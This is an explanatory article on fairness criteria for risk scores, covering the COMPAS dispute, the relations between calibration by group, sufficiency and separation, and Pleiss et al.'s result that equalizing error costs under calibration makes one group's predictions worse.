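# Calibration, sufficiency and accuracy in fair prediction, and what Pleiss et al. showed about their trade-off

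## Risk scores, groups and the three fairness criteria

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely an outcome, such as a loan default or a disease, is for a given person. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether such scores treat different groups of people alike. One standard they use is calibration, which requires scores to match actual rates within each group. For example, about 30 percent of the people in each group who score 0.3 should turn out to have the outcome. Another standard is that mistakes should be equally frequent in each group. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that calibration is hard to combine with even a weak version of equal errors, and readers often cite them for the broader claim that calibration makes predictions worse. Whether that claim is true depends on definitions that are easy to confuse.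 Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) point out in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that calibration became a common fairness criterion largely because of an argument over one product.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scores that the company Northpointe sold to American courts and prisons. It draws on 137 questions, none of them about race, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The score for recidivism, meaning a return to crime, runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

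In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County with their records over the next two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that, among defendants with no new arrest, 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

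Northpointe rejected this outright in its *Response to ProPublica*, objecting that the journalists had chosen statistics that ignore the two groups' different rates of recidivism. The company wanted to look instead at how many of the people who received a given score went on to reoffend. COMPAS did well on that test. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalysed about 5,000 of the cases and found that 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

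ProPublica stood by its findings and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought that such a system could be unbiased from the judge's point of view and biased from the defendant's. That seems about right. Neither side had its central percentages wrong. A judge wants to know what a score implies about the future, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no score can be fully unbiased in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect.

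### From scores to decisions

The standard notation comes from *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. The outcome Y is 1 if the person has the predicted outcome and 0 if not. The features X are the data the predictor has about the person, and A is the person's group. The score R is a number from 0 to 1. The decision Ŷ is a yes-or-no output based on the score, usually made by flagging everyone above a threshold. The base rate μ is the share of a group with Y = 1.

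In the Broward County data, Y = 1 means a new arrest within two years. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that this may be a biased measure of crime, since heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods can produce more arrests for the same conduct. Any such bias would affect every quantity below. A COMPAS score is not a probability, so a 7 does not mean a 70 percent risk or any other stated risk.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a medium or high score as the "yes" decision and gives these counts:

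| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

All the usual measures are fractions of these numbers. They differ in which people go into the denominator.

| Measure | Denominator | Black defendants | White defendants |
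|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | everyone | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False-positive rate: share flagged | people with no new arrest | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False-negative rate: share not flagged | people with a new arrest | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: share with a new arrest | people flagged | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |
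| False omission rate: share with a new arrest | people not flagged | 532 / 1,522 = 35.0% | 461 / 1,600 = 28.8% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates, and Northpointe based its defence on the positive predictive value. The false omission rate got less attention, although it differs more between the groups than the positive predictive value does. Among defendants labelled low risk, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants were arrested again. This is probably partly because the "low" label covers four scores and white defendants cluster towards the bottom of the scale.

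Denominators are easy to confuse. ProPublica's reply to Northpointe at one point describes the 45 percent as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom the tool misclassified, but that share is 37 percent (805 of 2,174). The 45 percent is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest whom the tool had rated higher-risk.

The counts also need correcting. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data processing mistake that raised the two-year recidivism rate in the full dataset from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The base rates and both predictive measures in the table are therefore wrong, and most likely too high. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates.

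### Three meanings of accuracy

The most familiar meaning of accuracy is the share of correct decisions, P(Ŷ = Y). From the counts above, it is 63.8 percent for Black defendants and 67.0 percent for white defendants. ProPublica's widely quoted statement that COMPAS was right 61 percent of the time gives the positive predictive value for all defendants together. The share of correct decisions was 65 percent. A useless predictor can still score well on this measure. For example, predicting that no white defendant in the table would reoffend would have been correct 61 percent of the time.

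Squared loss and logistic loss also measure a score's accuracy, but without a threshold. Squared loss, also known as the Brier score, is the average of (R − Y)². Logistic loss is the average of −[Y log R + (1 − Y) log(1 − R)]. Lower is better for both. Suppose two people have no new arrest, and one has a score of 0.6 and the other 0.9. With a threshold of one half, each counts as one wrong decision. But squared loss is 0.36 for the first and 0.81 for the second, and logistic loss is 0.92 and 2.30. Logistic loss grows without limit as a score approaches certainty in the wrong outcome. So "more accurate" can mean fewer wrong decisions or better probabilities, and a change to a score may improve one without changing the other.

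The best possible score for any set of features, called the Bayes-optimal score, is the true probability of the outcome given those features, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). Suppose that 100 people have identical features and 30 of them will have the outcome. Giving them all a score of 0.3 produces the lowest possible average squared loss, 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and 0.30 for a score of 0. The score is still far from perfect, because the features do not distinguish the 30 from the 70. Real data may not be enough to compute the Bayes-optimal score, since many combinations of features will be too rare for anyone to estimate their true rates.

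The optimal score depends on which features the predictor may use. If group membership A carries information about the outcome Y that the other features X lack, then P(Y = 1 | X, A) is a better score than P(Y = 1 | X). Liu and colleagues use P(Y = 1 | X, A) as their benchmark even for predictors that cannot use A, and they measure a score by its excess risk, which is its expected loss minus the benchmark's.

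### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Dozens of fairness criteria exist, but according to the textbook, there are essentially three different ones. Each is a statement of statistical independence, written with ⊥ for "is independent of" and a bar for "given". Because the criteria involve only A, Y and R, outsiders could test COMPAS even though Northpointe kept its formula secret.

**Independence** (R ⊥ A) means that the scores have the same distribution in every group. For decisions, it means flagging the same share of each group. COMPAS fell far short of this, flagging 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants. Independence is often called statistical or demographic parity. It ignores Y, so an employer can satisfy it by hiring at equal rates from two groups, even while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other.

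**Separation** (R ⊥ A | Y) requires that, among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group. For decisions, this means equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups, a condition also commonly called equalized odds. ProPublica's complaint was based on this criterion. The idea is that two people who will behave alike in future should face the same chance of a bad score, whatever their group.

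**Sufficiency** is Y ⊥ A | R: among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group. Written out for groups a and b,

A risk score R satisfies sufficiency if people with the same score have the same probability of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. For a binary outcome Y and a group attribute A with values a and b, this means that P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b) for every score r.

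Northpointe's defence of COMPAS appeals to sufficiency. If sufficiency holds for race, a judge who knows a defendant's score learns nothing more about the risk by also knowing the defendant's race. A score may satisfy sufficiency for one attribute but not for another. ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men, so the label overstated women's risk relative to men's.

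When applied to decisions, sufficiency requires the positive predictive value and the false omission rate to be equal across groups. "Predictive parity" is a convenient name for these two conditions together, though Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses it only for equal positive predictive value.

A weaker version of separation requires only that people with the same outcome have the same average score in each group. Pleiss and colleagues define the generalized false-positive rate as the average score of people without the outcome, E[R | Y = 0], and the generalized false-negative rate as the average of one minus the score among people with it, E[1 − R | Y = 1]. If the score is always 0 or 1, these are the ordinary error rates. When both rates are equal across groups, the score meets the conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues call balance for the negative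 class and balance for the positive class.

Separation requires the average score among people with the same outcome to match across groups, but matching averages do not guarantee separation. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), a blog post, treats the two as equivalent in its main text but corrects this in a footnote that credits Moritz Hardt. Suppose everyone without the outcome scores 0.3 in one group, while in another group half of them score 0.1 and half score 0.5. Both averages are 0.3, but with a threshold of 0.4, the false-positive rate is zero in the first group and 50 percent in the second.

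### Calibration, and the confusion of names

Sufficiency compares groups with each other and does not care what number the score carries. Calibration does. A score is calibrated overall if P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every score r, so that 60 of every 100 people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome. It is calibrated by group if the same holds inside each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a.

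A score can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for each group. Suppose everyone in two groups of equal size receives a score of 0.5, and the outcome occurs in 40 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other. The score matches the overall rate of 50 percent, but it is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Calibration by group rules this out and is slightly stronger than sufficiency. From here on, "calibration" means calibration by group.

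Papers use the word "calibration" for different criteria. Chouldechova's formal definition requires only that a given score carry the same risk in both groups, which is sufficiency. Pleiss and colleagues use the word for calibration by group. Chouldechova's finding that COMPAS is approximately well calibrated therefore concerns equal risk at equal scores. It could hardly concern calibration by group, because COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

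Even careful papers sometimes confuse calibration with sufficiency. Kleinberg and colleagues define calibration within groups in the strong sense, then give the weaker condition, that the outcome is independent of group given the score, as "another way of stating" it. Liu and colleagues separate the two in a footnote, but their abstract explains "group calibration" with the formula for sufficiency. Some of the confusion is inherited from older work. Educational testers, who spoke of predictive bias and test fairness, had a similar criterion by 1968, when Cleary compared the regression lines linking test scores to outcomes in different groups. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and little has changed since. Course notes from the University of Toronto in 2026 define calibration as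 sufficiency, while Dalhousie University's *Algorithmic bias & fairness frames*, from the same year, gives "calibration by group" as another name for equal positive predictive value.

Even if each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, the positive predictive value can differ between them after someone applies a threshold. Suppose the people flagged in one group mostly have scores just above the threshold, while those flagged in the other mostly have very high scores. The flagged people in the two groups will then reoffend at different rates. The first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) stated that the positive predictive values must be equal, but the 2017 version withdraws this claim.

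## Why calibration by group is stronger than sufficiency

### Calibration implies sufficiency, but not the reverse

Calibration by group requires the rate of the outcome at each score r to be r in every group. For any two groups a and b, it follows that

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b),

which is sufficiency. Both conditions apply only to scores that someone in the group actually has, as Benger and Ligett specify in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026). If nobody in group b has a score of 0.9, that score cannot be wrong about group b.

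A score can be sufficient without being calibrated by group. Suppose a score assigns 0.45 to half the people in each of two groups and 0.70 to the other half. In both groups, 55 percent of the people with the lower score have the outcome, and so do 80 percent of those with the higher score. The score is sufficient because each value corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but it is not calibrated because it understates everyone's risk by ten percentage points. Comparing the groups only with each other would not reveal this error.

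The repair is to write 0.55 in place of 0.45 and 0.80 in place of 0.70. The same trick works for any sufficient score. Let c(r) = P(Y = 1 | R = r) be the true rate among people with score r. Under sufficiency, c(r) is also the true rate among people with score r in each group separately. Now give everyone the new score c(R), and consider the people in group a whose new score is v. They may have had several different old scores, but each of those old scores had a true rate of v in group a. Any mixture of them therefore also has a rate of v, so

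P(Y = 1 | c(R) = v, A = a) = v,

and the new score is calibrated by group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove this in their textbook, and Benger and Ligett accordingly describe the converse as true "up to a relabeling".

The proof requires a single function c that maps each score to the correct risk in every group. If the same score corresponds to different risks in two groups, no single value can be correct for both. Calibration then requires a relabelling that depends on group membership, which the predictor may or may not be allowed to use.

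### Overall calibration is a different condition

Overall calibration, which pools the groups, neither implies sufficiency nor follows from it. The score with values 0.45 and 0.70 is sufficient but not calibrated overall. In the earlier example, everyone in two equally large groups scores 0.5, but the groups' true rates are 0.6 and 0.4. That score is calibrated overall but not sufficient, because the same 0.5 corresponds to different risks in the two groups.

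Sufficiency and overall calibration together are equivalent to calibration by group. Sufficiency makes the rate at score r in each group equal to the pooled rate at r, and overall calibration makes that pooled rate equal to r. Conversely, if every group has a rate of r at score r, so does the whole population. Calibration by group therefore adds only overall calibration to sufficiency. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, regard overall calibration as a measure of predictive performance, not a fairness concept.

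*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) discusses the confusion between calibration and sufficiency. Baumann and colleagues note that some researchers credit ordinary machine learning with both group calibration and sufficiency, while others hold that a calibrated score can have unequal positive predictive values. They endorse an explanation for this apparent contradiction, which is that calibration is a condition on every value of a score, whereas positive predictive value is a property of a yes-or-no decision. They add that calibration does not necessarily imply sufficiency when the groups have different distributions of risk.

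That last statement is true if "sufficiency" refers to decisions, which is how they use it, because a threshold can combine different mixtures of scores in different groups. It is also true if "calibration" means overall calibration, as the example with 0.5 shows. But when both terms apply to the same score, calibration by group does imply sufficiency. This implication is easy to reverse by mistake. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* correctly calls calibration by group the slightly stronger requirement in its main text, but its notes on the literature state that sufficiency implies calibration by group.

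### Splitting squared loss in two

To see what relabelling does to accuracy, it helps to separate two ways in which a score can be bad. Take all the people with score r, and let c be the share of them who have the outcome. Their average squared loss is

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c).

The first term on the right measures how far the number r is from the true rate. The second does not contain r at all, and depends only on which people share a score. Averaging over everyone, with C = P(Y = 1 | R) as the true rate at a person's score, gives

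E[(R − Y)²] = E[(R − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

The first part is the calibration error, and the second is usually called refinement. A low refinement value is good because it means people with the same score mostly have the same outcome.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the difference with a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces a 50 percent chance of rain has no calibration error but a refinement of 0.25, so the loss is 0.25. A second forecaster announces 75 percent on rainy days and 25 percent on dry days. This forecaster is badly miscalibrated, with a calibration error of 0.0625, but has sorted the days perfectly, so the refinement is zero and the total loss is a quarter of the first forecaster's.

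Foster and Hart trace the formula for squared loss to work by Sanders and Murphy in the 1960s and 1970s. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, prove a similar split for every proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe, as with squared loss and logistic loss. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the two parts calibration loss and refinement loss, and gives "reliability" and "resolution" as older terms.

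The calibration error in this formula is computed over everyone, so it may not reflect differences between groups. In the example where everyone scores 0.5 and the groups' true rates are 0.6 and 0.4, the overall calibration error is zero and all of the 0.25 loss is refinement. Applying the formula within each group gives the same total loss, but with a calibration error of 0.01 and a refinement of 0.24. For a sufficient score, both calculations give the same result because the true rate at each score is the same in every group.

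### Relabelling cannot raise the loss

Replacing each score with its true rate reduces the calibration error to zero. Refinement does not change, because people who shared a score still share one. Two old scores with the same true rate will merge, but as Foster and Hart point out, joining sets of people with equal averages leaves refinement unchanged. The loss therefore falls by exactly the old calibration error. No other relabelling can lower the loss further, because changing only the numbers cannot reduce refinement.

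In the example with scores of 0.45 and 0.70, each score is 0.1 away from its true rate, so the calibration error is 0.01. Relabelling lowers the squared loss from 0.2138 to 0.2038 and the logistic loss from 0.617 to 0.594. DeGroot and Fienberg make the general point using weather forecasting. Someone who knows nothing about the weather except what a forecaster predicts and how often those predictions come true can outscore the forecaster under any strictly proper scoring rule, unless the forecaster is already calibrated or as close to it as the permitted forecasts allow.

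Relabelling also raises the share of correct decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the original score gives the lower half a "no", which is right 45 percent of the time, and the upper half a "yes", which is right 80 percent of the time, for an average of 62.5 percent. After relabelling, both halves get a "yes", which is right 55 percent of the time for the lower half and 80 percent for the upper, for an average of 67.5 percent. At this threshold, replacing the old scores with true rates can never lower the share of correct decisions, because each decision then matches the more common outcome among people with the same score.

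This second gain is less impressive than it looks, because a threshold of 0.4 on the original score would have led to the same decisions. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that a relabelling that keeps people in the same order makes no new threshold rules possible and only changes where the threshold has to be. In this example, the better decisions also amount to saying "yes" to everybody, so they don't distinguish between people. Still, moving from sufficiency to calibration makes neither measure worse.

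That assumes someone knows the true rates. In practice people have to estimate them, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado advise doing so on data that played no part in training the model, since otherwise the score may look better calibrated than it is. Foster and Hart examine a harder version of the problem, in which outcomes arrive one at a time and may follow any pattern whatever. Their method replaces each forecast with the rate of the outcome on earlier occasions when the forecaster said the same thing. For a yes-or-no outcome, the resulting loss exceeds that of a relabelling done in hindsight by at most

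k(ln t + 1)/t,

where k is the number of distinct forecasts and t is the number of cases so far. With two scores and 10,000 people, the bound is about 0.002, well below the 0.01 that relabelling gains in the example. With 100 people it is 0.11, which guarantees nothing useful.

### Merging scores can raise it

Calibration does lose information if it is achieved by giving people with different risks the same score. Suppose we replace both scores in the example with 0.675, the average of the true rates 0.55 and 0.80. Half of each group had each score, so 67.5 percent of each group has the outcome, and the new score is calibrated by group. But it no longer separates the people at 55 percent risk from those at 80 percent.

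| Score | Calibrated by group? | Calibration error | Refinement | Squared loss | Correct at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or 0.70 | no | 0.0100 | 0.2038 | 0.2138 | 62.5% |
| 0.55 or 0.80 | yes | 0 | 0.2038 | 0.2038 | 67.5% |
| 0.675 for everyone | yes | 0 | 0.2194 | 0.2194 | 67.5% |

The merged score has a higher squared loss than even the miscalibrated score it replaced. The share of correct decisions does not reflect this damage at a threshold of 0.5, because everyone gets a "yes" under both calibrated scores. At a threshold of 0.6, only the calibrated score that still has two values could lead to different decisions for different people.

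Foster and Hart prove that merging never lowers refinement. The increase is the variance of the true rates among the people whose scores are merged, here 0.125², or about 0.0156. Forecasters use this quantity too. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* defines a forecast's resolution as the difference in loss between always announcing the base rate and announcing the recalibrated forecast. In the table, resolution is the third row minus the second, and reliability is the first row minus the second.

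Merging the two scores can also destroy sufficiency. If 70 percent of group a and 30 percent of group b had the higher score, the original score would still be sufficient, and relabelling would still make it calibrated. But after merging, people with the common score would have an outcome rate of 72.5 percent in group a and 62.5 percent in group b.

A score usually gives some people with different features the same value, even before anyone alters it, because it reduces many features to one number. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore divide refinement into two further parts: the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect use of the features, and the information in the features that the score discards. In one of their examples, a single feature splits the population in half, with true rates of 0.9 and 0.1, but everyone gets a score of 0.5. The squared loss is 0.25, of which 0.09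 is unavoidable given the feature and 0.16 comes from ignoring it. Recovering any of the 0.16 would take a different score, because this one is already perfectly calibrated and relabelling it cannot help.

### The base-rate score

The extreme case is a score that gives everyone their group's base rate μ. It is calibrated by group, since a share μ of the people with that score have the outcome. If the base rates differ, it is also trivially sufficient, because no score occurs in both groups and there is nothing to compare. Liu and colleagues call it a "pathological" score function.

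DeGroot and Fienberg had already described its equivalent in weather forecasting, a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. This forecaster is well calibrated but "clearly useless" to anyone who knows that frequency. They call one calibrated forecaster "sufficient" for another if the first could imitate the second's forecasts by adding random noise to their own, and they rank forecasters by this relation. The forecaster who always gives the base rate comes last, since any calibrated forecaster can imitate that, and the one who always correctly says 0 or 1 comes first. Sufficiency in the fairness sense corresponds to a stricter notion of theirs, under which the second forecast adds nothing about the chance of rain once the first is known. The fairness criterion replaces the second forecast with group membership.

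In ProPublica's uncorrected counts, the base-rate score would be 0.514 for every Black defendant and 0.394 for every white defendant. With a threshold of one half, it would flag all the Black defendants and none of the white ones, and it would be correct 55 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Its squared loss would be 0.245, only slightly below the 0.25 from giving everyone 0.5. Suppose a score instead gave each defendant the overall rearrest rate for their COMPAS label, which is 0.318 for those labelled low risk and 0.619 for the rest. Its loss would be lower, at 0.226, but it would not be calibrated by group, because the rearrest rate within each label differs somewhat by race.

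Many scores between the base-rate score and the best possible one are also calibrated by group. Liu and colleagues prove that a score is calibrated by group if it gives each person the true rate for people in the same group with the same summary of the features, however crude that summary is. If the summary keeps nothing, the result is the base-rate score, and if it keeps everything, the result is P(Y = 1 | X, A), the Bayes-optimal score with access to group membership. A score based only on a defendant's shoe size and race would be just as well calibrated as either, provided it gave the true rate for each combination of the two.

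## Pleiss et al.'s result: calibration with equal error costs makes predictions worse

Calibration by group does not limit how accurate a score can be, because the Bayes-optimal score with access to group membership is calibrated by group. Pleiss and colleagues studied what happens when a calibrated score must also have equal error costs in two groups with different base rates. If each group already has the best available calibrated score and the error costs differ, the only way to meet both conditions is to make one group's predictions worse, and sometimes even that does not work.

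### The line on which calibrated scores lie

Take one group with base rate μ, and write c_fp and c_fn for the generalized false-positive and false-negative rates of its score. People with the outcome make up a share μ of the group and have an average score of 1 − c_fn, while everyone else has an average score of c_fp. The average score in the whole group is therefore

μ(1 − c_fn) + (1 − μ)c_fp.

If the score is calibrated, this average equals the base rate, because a share r of the people scored r have the outcome. Setting the expression equal to μ and simplifying gives

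(1 − μ)c_fp = μ·c_fn, or c_fn = ((1 − μ)/μ)·c_fp.

Pleiss and colleagues take this equation from Kleinberg and colleagues, and most of their paper follows from it. The left side of the first version is the score given to people without the outcome, and the right side is the amount by which the scores of people with the outcome fall short of 1, both averaged over the whole group. The two sides are equal for any calibrated score. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but switching between calibrated scores for the same group can't do this.

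On a graph with c_fp on the horizontal axis and c_fn on the vertical, a group's calibrated scores all lie on one straight line through the origin. The slope is 4 for a base rate of 0.2 and 1.5 for a base rate of 0.4. The scores range from perfect prediction at the origin to the base-rate score, where c_fp = μ and c_fn = 1 − μ.

A score's position on the line also determines its squared loss. A calibrated score has no calibration error, so its squared loss L is pure refinement, E[R(1 − R)]. In their supplement, Pleiss and colleagues show that c_fp equals this quantity divided by 1 − μ, and that c_fn equals it divided by μ. Hence

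L = (1 − μ)c_fp = μ·c_fn.

If one calibrated score for a group has a lower false-positive rate, false-negative rate or squared loss than another, it is therefore lower on all three. The squared loss L ranges from 0 for perfect prediction to μ(1 − μ) for the base-rate score.

### Why equal error rates conflict with calibration

If two groups have the same c_fp and c_fn, their scores are at the same point on the graph. But groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes that meet only at the origin. Calibrated scores for such groups can therefore have equal generalized error rates only if the scores are perfect for both groups.

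This is the impossibility theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. It has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the conditions can hold together, for example when everyone gets the base-rate score. The conditions can still fail, because a score may be more informative about one group than the other.

More data would not remove the conflict, because the theorem holds even for a predictor that knows the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features. Kleinberg and colleagues also allow the predictor to assign scores partly at random. Their result also applies to scores that human officials produce.

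Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much either. Suppose the base rates are 0.2 and 0.4, the generalized error rates are exactly equal, and each group's average score is within 0.01 of its base rate. The equations above then imply that c_fp is at most 0.03 and c_fn at most 0.07, far lower than the error rates of most real predictors. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that if the violations are small, the data must be close to one of the two exceptions. Pleiss and colleagues give an explicit bound, but it contains a constant that exceeds 300,000 in this example, and they say they did not intend the bound to be tight.

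The argument uses only each group's average score, so it also works for a score that is right on average in each group but wrong at particular values. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Stewart and colleagues (2024) with showing that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

### The version for decisions

Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. As shares of a whole group, wrongly flagged people make up (1 − μ)·FPR and rightly flagged people make up μ(1 − FNR), where FPR and FNR are the ordinary false-positive and false-negative rates. The ratio of the first share to the second is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Rearranging gives

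FPR = (μ/(1 − μ)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false-negative rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate. The one useful exception is a rule that never flags anyone wrongly. Its PPV is 1 and its false-positive rate is zero in both groups, so the groups can have the same false-negative rate even if that rate isn't zero.

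By ProPublica's counts, the difference in base rates explains about 17 of the 21 percentage points between Black and white defendants' false-positive rates under COMPAS. The rate for Black defendants was 44.8 percent. If white defendants had had the same PPV and false-negative rate as Black defendants, their lower base rate would have given them a false-positive rate of 27.5 percent. These figures are rough, because the data processing mistake that Barenstein found raised both base rates.

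Some critics of ProPublica thought its cutoff of 4 was too low and suggested 7 instead. Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at that cutoff as well. She also calculated how such differences would affect sentences if everyone flagged got the maximum penalty and everyone else got the minimum. If the two penalties were a year apart, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would get sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not be rearrested.

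Choosing equal error rates over calibration can also make decisions less accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent and a score that is calibrated by construction. Removing the gap in error rates lowers the share of correct decisions from 75.1 to 72.9 percent. It also lowers the positive predictive value in the second group from 68.5 to 53.9 percent, so a "high-risk" label becomes much weaker evidence about a member of that group.

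### Asking for one equal cost

Since nobody can have calibration and both equal error rates, Pleiss and colleagues tried asking for less. They define the cost of a score for a group as

g = a·c_fp + b·c_fn,

where the weights a and b are not negative and at least one of them is positive. The weights may differ between groups. An equal-cost constraint requires g to be the same in both groups. With a = 1 and b = 0 it requires equal generalized false-positive rates, which might suit a court that worries mainly about people who will not reoffend. With a = 0 and b = 1 it requires equal generalized false-negative rates, and other weights combine the two.

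For a calibrated score, c_fp = L/(1 − μ) and c_fn = L/μ, so the cost is just a multiple of the squared loss:

g = (a/(1 − μ) + b/μ)·L.

An equal-cost constraint therefore fixes the ratio between the two groups' squared losses. With base rates of 0.2 and 0.4, equal false-negative rates require the squared loss to be twice as high in the second group as in the first. Equal false-positive rates require it to be three-quarters as high. The losses of the best available scores would have either ratio only by coincidence.

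If each group already has the calibrated score with the lowest error cost anyone can find for it, the only way to equalize the costs is to raise the cost for group 2, the group with the lower cost. While its score stays calibrated, group 2's cost can rise no higher than that of its base-rate score, which assigns the group's base rate to every member and has the highest cost of any calibrated score. Calibrated scores with equal costs therefore exist if and only if group 1's cost is no higher than that maximum.

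When a solution exists, a simple algorithm finds it. The algorithm estimates group 2's base rate μ₂ from data that played no part in training. For each person in group 2, it then discards the score with probability α and gives the person μ₂ instead. Everyone else keeps their score. The new cost lies a fraction α of the way from group 2's old cost to the cost of its base-rate score, so the required probability is

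α = (group 1's cost − group 2's cost) / (cost of group 2's base-rate score − group 2's cost).

The new score is still calibrated. The people who now have the score μ₂ are a random sample of the group, so a share μ₂ of them have the outcome. The people who kept a given score are a random sample of those who had it before, so the same share of them have the outcome as before.

### A worked example

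Suppose group 1 has a base rate of 0.2 and a calibrated score with c_fp = 0.10 and c_fn = 0.40. Group 2 has a base rate of 0.4 and a calibrated score with c_fp = 0.20 and c_fn = 0.30. The squared losses are 0.08 and 0.12. To equalize the false-negative rates, group 2's must rise to 0.40. Its base-rate score has a false-negative rate of 0.60, so

α = (0.40 − 0.30)/(0.60 − 0.30) = 1/3.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 before | Group 2 after |
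|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized false-negative rate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Generalized false-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| Squared loss | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The false-negative rates are now equal, with no benefit to group 1. However, group 2's squared loss has risen by a third, and the gap in false-positive rates has grown from 0.10 to 0.167.

Suppose group 2 has 2,100 members. One score that fits the numbers is 0.7 for 1,200 of them, of whom 840 have the outcome, and 0 for the other 900, none of whom do. The algorithm picks a third of each set and changes the scores of these 700 people to 0.4. They include 300 people who had correctly been given a 0, and 280 people with the outcome who had been given a 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of correct decisions in group 2 falls from 82.9 to 75.2 percent.

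Equalizing false-positive rates in the same example would make predictions worse for group 1 instead. Group 2's rate of 0.20 is higher, so group 1's must rise from 0.10 to 0.20. But 0.20 is the rate of group 1's base-rate score, so α = 1, and everyone in group 1 would have to get the same score. If prediction in group 2 were a little worse, with c_fp = 0.25 and c_fn = 0.375, there would be no solution, because no calibrated score for group 1 has a false-positive rate above 0.20.

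### Why no calibrated score does better

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no method can do less damage than replacing scores at random, as measured by generalized error rates. Group 1's cost cannot fall, so group 2's cost must be at least as high as group 1's. In group 2, each level of cost corresponds to a single point on the line of calibrated scores. Every calibrated score with the required cost therefore has the same c_fp, c_fn and squared loss, whatever method produced it.

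A different method can change whose predictions become less accurate. In the example, it could group 200 of the 900 people with a score of 0 with the 1,200 people with a score of 0.7, and give all 1,400 a score of 0.6. This score is calibrated, since 840 of the 1,400 have the outcome. The generalized error rates are again 0.267 and 0.40, and the squared loss is again 0.16.

Pleiss et al. object to their own solution because it equalizes costs only by making predictions strictly worse for one group, and because it withholds information for people picked at random, which treats members of the same group unequally. A better method might ease the second problem, but it would leave at least as much error in total. Pleiss et al. also doubt that people would accept a coin toss in consequential decisions, such as those in health care or criminal justice.

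Theorem 1 in Pleiss et al. extends the impossibility result from equal error rates to any two different equal-cost constraints. If the base rates differ and calibrated scores satisfy both constraints, the scores must be perfect. Each constraint fixes a ratio between the losses L₁ and L₂, so if one requires L₂ = 2L₁ and the other requires L₂ = 0.75L₁, both losses must be zero.

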